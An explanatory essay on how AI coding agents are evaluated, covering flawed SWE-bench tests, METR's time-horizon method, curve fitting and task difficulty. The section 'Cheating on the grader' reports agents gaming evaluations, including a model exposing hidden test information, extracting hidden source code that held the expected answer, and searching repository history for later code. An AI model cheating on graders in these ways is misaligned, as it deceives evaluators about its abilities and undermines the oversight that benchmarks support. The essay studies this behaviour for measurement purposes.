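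| Flaw | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for things the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In a problem from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail the tests. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy is based on a change that fixed three issues. The agent sees the description of only one, but the tests cover all three.

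The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of all 500 in the benchmark, and there may be more among those that OpenAI did not audit. That is still a lot, because the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. The leading model was failing about 96 problems, and flawed tests could have caused up to 82 of those failures.

The true number was probably lower, because models sometimes passed tests they should not have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Passing such problems is better evidence of prior exposure than of skill.

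METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because a flawed test can reject correct work, but an agent's patch may also fail it because the patch is bad. METR's sample was also small and not random, and it was not restricted to problems that a strong model kept failing.

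Checking only one kind of verdict finds only one kind of error. An audit of failures can show that the tests are too strict, while a review of passes can show that they are too lenient. To correct a score, testers need both. If a share *s* of an agent's solutions pass the tests, a share *p* of the passing ones are usable, and a share *f* of the failing ones are usable, then the true completion rate is

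*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

If an agent passes 60 per cent of the tests, and half of its passing solutions and 4 per cent of its failing ones are usable, roughly as in METR's review, its true success rate is 0.30 + 0.016, or about 32 per cent. The errors would cancel out only if three quarters of the failing solutions were usable, which is implausible for an average agent of 2025. It is less implausible for a strong agent, which has already solved most of the sound problems, so more of its remaining failures are on flawed ones.

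OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

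Many tests in SWE-bench Pro were too strict and could reject correct solutions, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers gave weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the AI-assisted review found.

The best published pass rate was 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. The engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on tasks they considered broken. Weak tests, lucky guesses and remembered solutions could each explain some of them. VentureBeat reports that a separate audit by Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Datacurve has released a competing benchmark, so it had a motive to find faults, but its result is close to OpenAI's.

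### Cheating on the grader

An agent can also pass by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, Sol's trial submissions included code that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

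The US standards agency NIST defines cheating more broadly, as any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule and could not have known better. For example, users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching a repository's history for later versions of the code. A programmer might do this innocently, but a test that allows it no longer measures whether the agent can fix the bug. Loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that follows the intent of the instructions scores lower than one that exploits the loopholes.

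Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic measured cheating directly by building versions of common benchmarks that can be passed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, according to NIST, and more capable models generally cheated more. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) considers the overall evidence on that last point mixed but finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

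On its main task suite, METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review each suspicious run. They still have to decide how to score the runs in which the agent cheated. For Sol, this decision changed the 50 per cent time horizon by a factor of more than 20:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
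| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change an agent's measured performance. Suppose an agent has ten runs on a group of long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 3/10, or 30 per cent. Dropping the cheating runs gives 3/6, or 50 per cent, and counting them as successes gives 7/10, or 70 per cent. The first rule puts the agent's time horizon below the length of these tasks, the second at about their length, and the third above it, where there may be hardly any tasks to measure it with. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take people 16 hours or more.

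*Counting cheating as failure* is METR's standard method. It fits the meaning of autonomous completion, because an agent that copies the expected answer has not done the work, and its user could not rely on it when there is no answer to copy. The drawback is that the agent might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case people who use the score to assess dangers would underestimate what the agent can do.

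*Leaving the runs out* treats them as missing data, because a run with a stolen answer is no evidence of whether the agent could have found it honestly. This would work well if agents cheated at random, but Rogero notes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, the missing runs are disproportionately ones that would have failed, and dropping them makes the agent look better than it is. For Sol, dropping the runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

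The case for *counting cheating as success* is that the agent produced a result the grader accepted, and that finding an exploit can take skill. The wording of the task may also contribute to the cheating, since METR believes that prompts and instructions affect how often models cheat. But this rule is the hardest to defend as an estimate of software ability, because extracting the answer to a 20-hour task may be much easier than doing the task and requires a different skill. The rule is more useful as a rough upper limit for someone who worries about what the agent could do.

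METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's abilities. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on how much cheating METR detected, since a run that passes by undetected cheating counts as an honest success. The 71-hour and 270-hour figures are far above 16 hours, the length beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. The 11.3-hour figure is below that limit, but its interval extends well past 16 hours and does not include the uncertainty about how to score cheating. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

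## Time horizons: measuring agents by how long tasks take people

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are all 50 per cent time horizons. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's graph of these horizons is probably the best-known comparison between agents and programmers, and people often misread it.

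### What the hours refer to

A time horizon is measured in the hours a person would need for a task. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person four hours in well under an hour, since agents are usually faster than people on the tasks they complete. It may also run all day and fail. METR describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, so a user can't infer from it how long the agent will keep working.

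The horizon does not measure the share of jobs an agent can do. METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not do a day's work in just any job. The human times are those of newcomers to a project, not of employees who know it. The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

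Even within METR's suite, a 50 per cent success rate is an average over tasks, and the agent completes some of them every time and others never.

### From results to a curve

METR first gives each task a human time, *t*. This is usually the geometric mean of the contractors' times on successful attempts, and otherwise an estimate. The agent then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to *t*.

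The curve assumes that the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, fall by the same factor each time the task gets twice as long. Going from one minute to two then makes as much difference as going from eight hours to 16. If *h* is the length at which the odds are even and *b* is the steepness of the curve, then

odds = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

The probability of success is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives

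*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon.

With only two groups of tasks, *h* and *b* can be worked out by hand. Suppose an agent completes 75 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its odds are 3 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 3 on the long ones, so they fall by a factor of 9 while the length rises by a factor of 16. The steepness is log 9 / log 16, or about 0.8. The odds are even halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(1 × 16), or 4 hours. The curve with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 0.8 then gives a prediction for any length:

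| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.2 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 9.2 | 10% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since this imaginary agent attempted nothing longer than 16 hours.

With more than 200 tasks, no curve of this kind passes through every result. METR therefore looks for the values of *h* and *b* that make the agent's whole record most probable. If the agent succeeded in a share *S* of its runs at a task, that task contributes

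*S* log *p* + (1 − *S*) log(1 − *p*)

to the total, and the fitting program searches for the highest total. Similar tasks count for less. Each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of 16 tasks has as much influence as four unrelated ones.

### Higher success rates

Solving the formula for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

For 80 per cent, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, so the imaginary agent's 80 per cent horizon is 4 × 0.25^(1/0.8) hours, or about 42 minutes. That is less than a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon. Halving the length of a task improves this agent's odds by a factor of only about 1.7, so it takes two and a half halvings to get from even odds to 4 to 1, the odds at an 80 per cent success rate.

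The gap between the two horizons therefore depends entirely on the steepness of the curve. Three agents with the same 50 per cent horizon of four hours could have very different horizons at higher rates:

| Steepness *b* | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.5 minutes | 0.15 seconds |
| 0.8 | 42 minutes | 46 seconds |
| 1.6 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 14 minutes |

Real agents can have even flatter curves than the imaginary one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a steepness of just under 0.6.

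Some of this flatness comes from the fitting method. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks. If the curve gives a task a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. A flatter curve fits such failures better because it predicts a lower chance of success on easy tasks. It also predicts a higher chance of success on hard tasks, which raises the 50 per cent horizon.

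METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every run at tasks that take people under 15 minutes. This improved its record, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A lower 50 per cent horizon therefore doesn't always mean a worse agent.

METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 independent successes in a row. Repeated runs at one task are not independent, so testers would need about 300 different tasks of similar length, more than METR's whole suite contains. If 2 per cent of the tasks rejected correct answers, even a perfect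 agent would score only 98 per cent. People would also struggle to meet the standard. METR mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100.

### From the 2025 paper to Time Horizon 1.1

Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that the 50 per cent horizon of the leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or grown about 3.4-fold a year. They found that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at some date. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

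In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the same method with a larger suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The total rose from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimated times. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, but the move changed the results much less than the new tasks did.

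METR re-estimated 14 models. The figures for some of them, in minutes, show how far a change of tasks can move a horizon:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older model moved down and the newer ones up, so progress looks faster. On the original suite, Opus 4.5's horizon is 34 times as long as this GPT-4's. On the new one it is 89 times as long, although the models are the same. The doubling times changed accordingly:

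| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimate from the original suite is now 196 days instead of 207 because it includes models from later in 2025. The agreement between the two long-run figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR did not retest any model from before 2023 and used the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both columns. A doubling time of 89 days would mean growth by a factor of about 17 a year, compared with 3.6 for the long-run trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things, but it still considers the new suite better.

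### The March 2026 correction

The fitting program had also contained a mistake. It subtracted a penalty based on *b*², a common way to stop a model from fitting noise, which made every curve flatter than the data justified. METR effectively removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

The imaginary agent shows why flattening the curve raises a strong model's 50 per cent horizon. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so the data constrain the curve best at those shorter lengths. Suppose they hold it at 75 per cent success on one-hour tasks. If a penalty then reduces *b* from 0.8 to 0.7, the curve falls more slowly from that point and reaches 50 per cent at about 4.9 hours instead of 4. The 80 per cent horizon falls from 42 minutes to 40. For a weak agent, most of the data lie above the horizon, so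 flattening the curve lowers the 50 per cent horizon. The mistake therefore exaggerated the difference between old and new models.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

The corrected 50 per cent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is 11 hours 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how far this outpaced the forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had made in January. She had extended the long-run trend and got a leading horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. She then raised her median guess to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was most of the way to 15 hours.

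Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because few of METR's tasks are hard enough to show where the model starts to fail. The top is about 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to between 11 months and two years of progress at the doubling times in the table above. The bottom is the same as January's estimate for Opus 4.5, but this does not mean that the two models might be equally good. Both attempted largely the same tasks, so METR can be more confident that one is better than the other than it can be about either horizon. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 is better than its predecessors but that it is hard to say by how much, and therefore leaves open whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

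METR gave a lower bound instead of a point estimate for the next leading model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 8 May 2026, it listed the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound is compatible with almost any rate of growth, so this result doesn't show whether the faster trend holds. METR also lacks the staff to test every release, and in May it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

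### The update of November 2026

A suite that has become too easy needs harder tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), covers tests of public models that bear on how much AI could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a new version of the time-horizon graph with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The models were still improving exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but they did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

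Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable agents, but it is harder to establish how long those tasks take people. At $80 an hour, three contractors who each spent 160 hours on one task would cost $38,400 before any bonuses, and they might not all succeed. Estimates are much cheaper but less accurate. When METR compared estimates with measured times, 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. A task that METR estimates at 100 hours could easily take 25 hours or 400.

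In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, reran METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's better contractors took on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

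### One scale for weak and strong models

As models improve, the result of comparing them with the median programmer changes only once, when they pass the median, while the time horizon rises with each improvement. In Lee's rounded figures, it rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is 1,440 times the first figure. A percentage score on a fixed test could hardly cover that range, because GPT-3.5 would score close to zero on a test hard enough for Opus 4.6.

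A manager can also use the horizon to predict an agent's chance of success on a particular job. If the job would take a newcomer two hours, the curve for the imaginary agent puts that chance at 64 per cent. She could not get such a number from knowing that the agent outscores the median programmer. The prediction is reliable only if the job resembles METR's tasks, but she can check it.

Testers can also extend METR's scale by adding longer tasks. A task that takes people 20 hours has a place on the scale before any agent attempts it. If testers add 20 hard tasks to an ordinary test, however, everyone's percentage falls and the old scores are no longer comparable. METR's scale is not perfectly stable either, since GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when the tasks changed.

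Like the median, the time horizon summarises many tasks in one number and depends on some link between which tasks are hard for people and which are hard for agents. The link can be weaker for the horizon, which only requires that agents fail more often, on average, on tasks that take people longer.

### Whether time is the right unit

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject even this weaker link, arguing that time is the wrong unit and that a 50 per cent success rate is too low a standard.

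The first objection has a good deal of truth. A task may take a person three hours because it requires an insight that is slow to find, or because it requires 300 small edits. An agent's speed and steadiness on repetitive work give it an advantage only in the second case. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for a task's difficulty for a model.

The time a task takes people can be a useful unit even if it does not measure what makes the task difficult. It only has to sort tasks well enough that agents succeed less often as the time rises, and across METR's suite they do. Researchers could instead estimate each task's difficulty for models directly from the models' own results. METR lists a version of this among the reasonable changes it has not yet made. It would probably predict agents' results better, but a manager would not know what to do with the information that an agent can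 handle "difficulty 7.2", whereas she has some idea of what a programmer does in an afternoon.

The objection is much stronger against people who quote a horizon without mentioning the tasks it was measured on. METR expects a single agent's horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, but it may have a much shorter one on other computer work. A horizon three orders of magnitude shorter would be about 43 seconds.

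### Whether half the time is good enough

A 50 per cent standard looks lenient, since no firm would keep a programmer who failed at half of her assignments. METR also reports 80 per cent horizons, which Witkin points out rise at a similar rate but are far shorter. He thinks people read too much into even the 80 per cent figures, given how unrealistic the tasks are.

A statistical reason to use the 50 per cent horizon, *h*, is that it is steadier than the 80 per cent horizon, though neither is very precise. The formula for every other horizon multiplies *h* by a term that depends on the curve's steepness, *b*, so any error in *b* carries over. When METR tested other reasonable curves, recent models' 50 per cent horizons fell by up to 35 per cent, while their 80 per cent horizons rose by up to 100 per cent.

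The choice of bar doesn't affect the trend if all models have equally steep curves, because the 80 per cent horizon is then always the same fraction of the 50 per cent horizon, and both double at the same rate. The Decoder's figures for Opus 4.5 seem to show that steepness differs, since its 50 per cent horizon was a record while its 80 per cent horizon was about the same as those of older models. However, METR found that assuming one steepness for all models predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than using a separate steepness for each. The apparent difference may therefore be mostly noise, in which case a stricter bar would shorten every horizon without slowing its growth. METR expects the same to hold at success rates above 80 per cent, but has no measurements there.

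The success rate an agent needs to be worth using depends on how easily its user can recognise a failure. Suppose a task would take her four hours and the agent completes it half the time. If checking the result takes 30 minutes, and she does the work herself whenever the agent fails, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours, saving an hour and a half. If checking takes two hours, she saves nothing. In general, trying the agent first saves time only if checking takes less than *p* × *t*, where *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time the task would take her.

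An attacker who can try repeatedly, and who knows at once when an attempt has worked, can also do well with a 50 per cent success rate, so people who assess dangers have good reason to watch the 50 per cent horizon. Marcus and Davis's objection is right for work that nobody will check. Even an 80 per cent success rate would usually be far too low for such work, and METR's suite has too few tasks to measure the rates that would be high enough.

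## Tasks of equal length that are not equally hard for agents

Knowing that an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks isn't enough to predict whether it can complete a particular one. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its original horizon of 137 minutes. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks in every run and another third in none. Its results varied between runs only on the remaining third. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each task in each run, it would be expected to succeed in all of eight runs on only one task in 256.

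Errors in the human times can't explain this split, so the tasks must differ in something other than length. Each measured time is an average of about four people's times and is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. On a curve of ordinary steepness, an error of that size changes a predicted success rate from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent, and an error of a factor of four changes it only to 75 per cent.

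### How closely success follows human time

Over a wide range of task lengths, the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for agents. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83 per cent of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate (R² of about 0.83). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

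METR suggests that agents have more trouble carrying out long sequences of actions than performing any single step. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake would finish about 90 per cent of ten-step tasks but only 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. Length would lower the success rate less if the agent could correct its mistakes.

### Measuring difficulty without timing anyone

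Researchers can also estimate how hard a task is for models from the models' results alone. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, gives each test-taker an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and to 88 per cent when it is two units higher. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties by searching for the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. A task that only the strongest agents solve gets a high difficulty, and an agent that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

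*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the results of many models on several benchmarks, including METR's original 170 tasks. Its version multiplies the gap between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty by a third number, for how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. If an agent's ability is one unit above the difficulty, its chance of success is 62 per cent when this number is 0.5 and 88 per cent when it is 2. Results were available for only about half of the possible pairs of model and task, but the method can place two models on one scale even if they attempted different tasks, as long as enough other results connect them.

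The estimated difficulty of METR's tasks rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the human times, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to a human time 2.26 times as long, so a task that takes people ten times as long is about 2.8 units harder. This is good evidence for METR's approach because the difficulties were estimated without using the human times, but it comes from METR's own tasks rather than a new set.

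Liu and colleagues mainly want to use models' results on a task to estimate how long it would take people, which would be far cheaper than hiring programmers. They tried this on four other benchmarks, and their forecast from model results has the time horizon doubling about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure.

The reverse inference can fail badly on individual kinds of task. For example, it would lead one to expect people to be quick at the number puzzles of Wang and colleagues, which took people the most effort and models the least. It also cannot be used for tasks that no model can solve, which are the ones where a forecaster would most like to know how long people take. Liu and colleagues dropped such tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, because they could not estimate the tasks' difficulty reliably.

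### A strong correlation that fails up close

An R² of 0.81 is compatible with GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours because METR's suite covers a much wider range of lengths. Its tasks run from one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings, and it isn't surprising that agents find choosing a file name easier than a week's engineering.

If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, with the same scatter around the line everywhere, time would explain about 14 per cent of the variation in difficulty among tasks within a factor of ten in length, such as those between 30 minutes and five hours. Among tasks within a factor of two, it would explain about 1.5 per cent. The real tasks are not spread so evenly, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. The difference in length should have almost no bearing on whether someone gives an agent a particular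 two-hour job or a particular three-hour one.

Repeated runs also suggest that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If the chance of success depended only on human time and the agent's overall ability, and the runs were independent, every run should have passed or every run failed in about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83 per cent. Most of the uncertainty about whether an agent will succeed is therefore uncertainty about the task, and running the agent again does little to reduce it.

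### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve whose slope can vary. They found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes.

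Imaginary numbers show what this does to time horizons. Let the difficulty be 0 for three-minute tasks, 0.3 for 30-minute tasks and 3 for five-hour tasks, and take three agents with abilities of 0, 0.3 and 3:

| Human time | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 57% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 43% | 50% | 94% |
| 5 hours | 5% | 6% | 50% |

The horizons are 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, so METR's graph would show two equal jumps, even though the second took nine times as much improvement as the first. The second agent is barely better than the first at any task, while the third is much better than both. In the real data, too, Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a system with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ little at any task length.

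They checked the flexible curve by fitting it to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, until every family had been held out once. It predicted better than the best straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from six GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most systems the improvement was within the margin of error, and for the strongest ones the two curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore changes the early part of the graph far more than the horizon of any current agent.

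One possible reason a 25-minute task would be no harder for AI than a three-minute one is that reading takes up much of people's time on METR's short tasks. A task that takes people longer only because its instructions are longer need not be harder for an agent. This is a guess, and the same data might fit other explanations, such as a change in the type of task at around that length.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the systems' abilities directly, without converting them to human time. After being rescaled to fit, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. So METR's graph may be a better picture of how fast ability is growing than of how many hours of human work the agents can handle.

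Even on an ability scale, equal steps may not mean equal gains in capability. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. In item response theory, each extra unit of ability does multiply the odds of success on any task by the same factor. But that factor describes results on the tasks in the suite, and a suite with more drudgery and fewer puzzles could change the distances between the same agents. Lewis's objection is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that newer models complete longer tasks, which doesn't depend on equal steps.

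The relationship between task length and difficulty could also change beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks until its update of November 2026. If difficulty levels off again at, say, two weeks of human work, time horizons will rise sharply with little change in the agents. If difficulty starts to rise more steeply with length, time horizons will appear to stall.

### Messiness

METR's best-known attempt to describe what makes a task hard, apart from length, is its list of 16 messiness factors. Kwa and colleagues gave each task one point for every factor present. Some factors concern the goal, such as whether the instructions omit how the work will be scored, or whether a program alone cannot judge success. Others concern the environment, such as whether it changes while the agent works, whether a resource is limited, or whether a mistake cannot be undone. Tasks also get points if the agent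 must coordinate with others in real time, seek out missing information, or deal with a situation unlike earlier ones.

Messier tasks were harder for agents than cleaner tasks of the same length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 per cent lower than predicted from human completion time alone. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seems to have lowered their time horizon without slowing its growth.

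The suite is poorly suited to studying this, because its tasks averaged only about 3 points out of 16 and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Applying the figure of 8 per cent per point to such work would mean extrapolating from very different tasks. Witkin quotes METR as saying that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, which leaves less room for open-ended work and sensible value judgements. METR also says that none of the tasks involve other agents and few have serious consequences for a single mistake.

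The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for more objective reasons why agents are so much better at some tasks than at others. It used METR's transcripts to test several explanations and found little or no support for any of them. The post attributes this mainly to the dataset and the method, but its author also became somewhat more convinced that simple, measurable properties of tasks don't describe the pattern well.

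That result is less discouraging than it looks. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that agents do best on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. A suite in which a program scores every task cannot test this properly, because it has no hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The messiness ratings may also have shown an effect because people judging a task can notice things that a count of files or commands misses.

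### Clear specifications and quick feedback

The tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, are at the opposite extreme from messy ones. The agent has to write a new version of an existing command-line program without seeing the source code. It can run the original as often as it likes, so it can always find out what the new program should do, and it can find its mistakes by giving both programs the same input and comparing the output.

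Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The researchers guessed that this would take a human engineer two to 17 weeks without AI. The same model has a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's main suite.

One success of this kind does not establish a horizon of weeks. Opus 4.6's two published horizons imply a success curve with a steepness of about 0.6. A curve that flat predicts a 24 per cent chance of success on tasks that take a human two working weeks and 8 per cent on tasks that take 17, so an agent that attempts several such projects should occasionally complete one. The human time is also a guess, and the model may have seen the toolkit's source code in training, since it is public. Still, the result is what one would expect if precise specifications and quick feedback make long tasks much easier for agents.

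METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which draws partly on information from AI companies, fits this pattern too. It concludes that when progress is easy to verify, agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as reimplementing software, finding vulnerabilities and optimising code. The agents did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or a good understanding of what an adversary would do.

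Easy checking could help agents during a task by letting them see when an attempt has failed and try again, which suits them because they work quickly and don't get bored. It could also help developers train the model beforehand, since reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and is much easier to apply when a program can recognise success. If the advantage comes mostly from feedback during the task, users can create it themselves by writing good tests. If it comes mostly from training, better tests at work will help less, and progress on unverifiable tasks will depend on developers finding another way to train for them.

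Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* has some evidence on how training affects progress. It found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to check. It did not find a speed-up on a version of WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

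Novelty is the hardest of these features to isolate. WeirdML's problems are meant to be unfamiliar, yet Håvard Tveit Ihle, who created the benchmark, estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon on them at about 38 hours, three times its horizon on METR's suite. Such problems may still call for familiar methods, as most machine-learning problems do.

### Horizons in other domains

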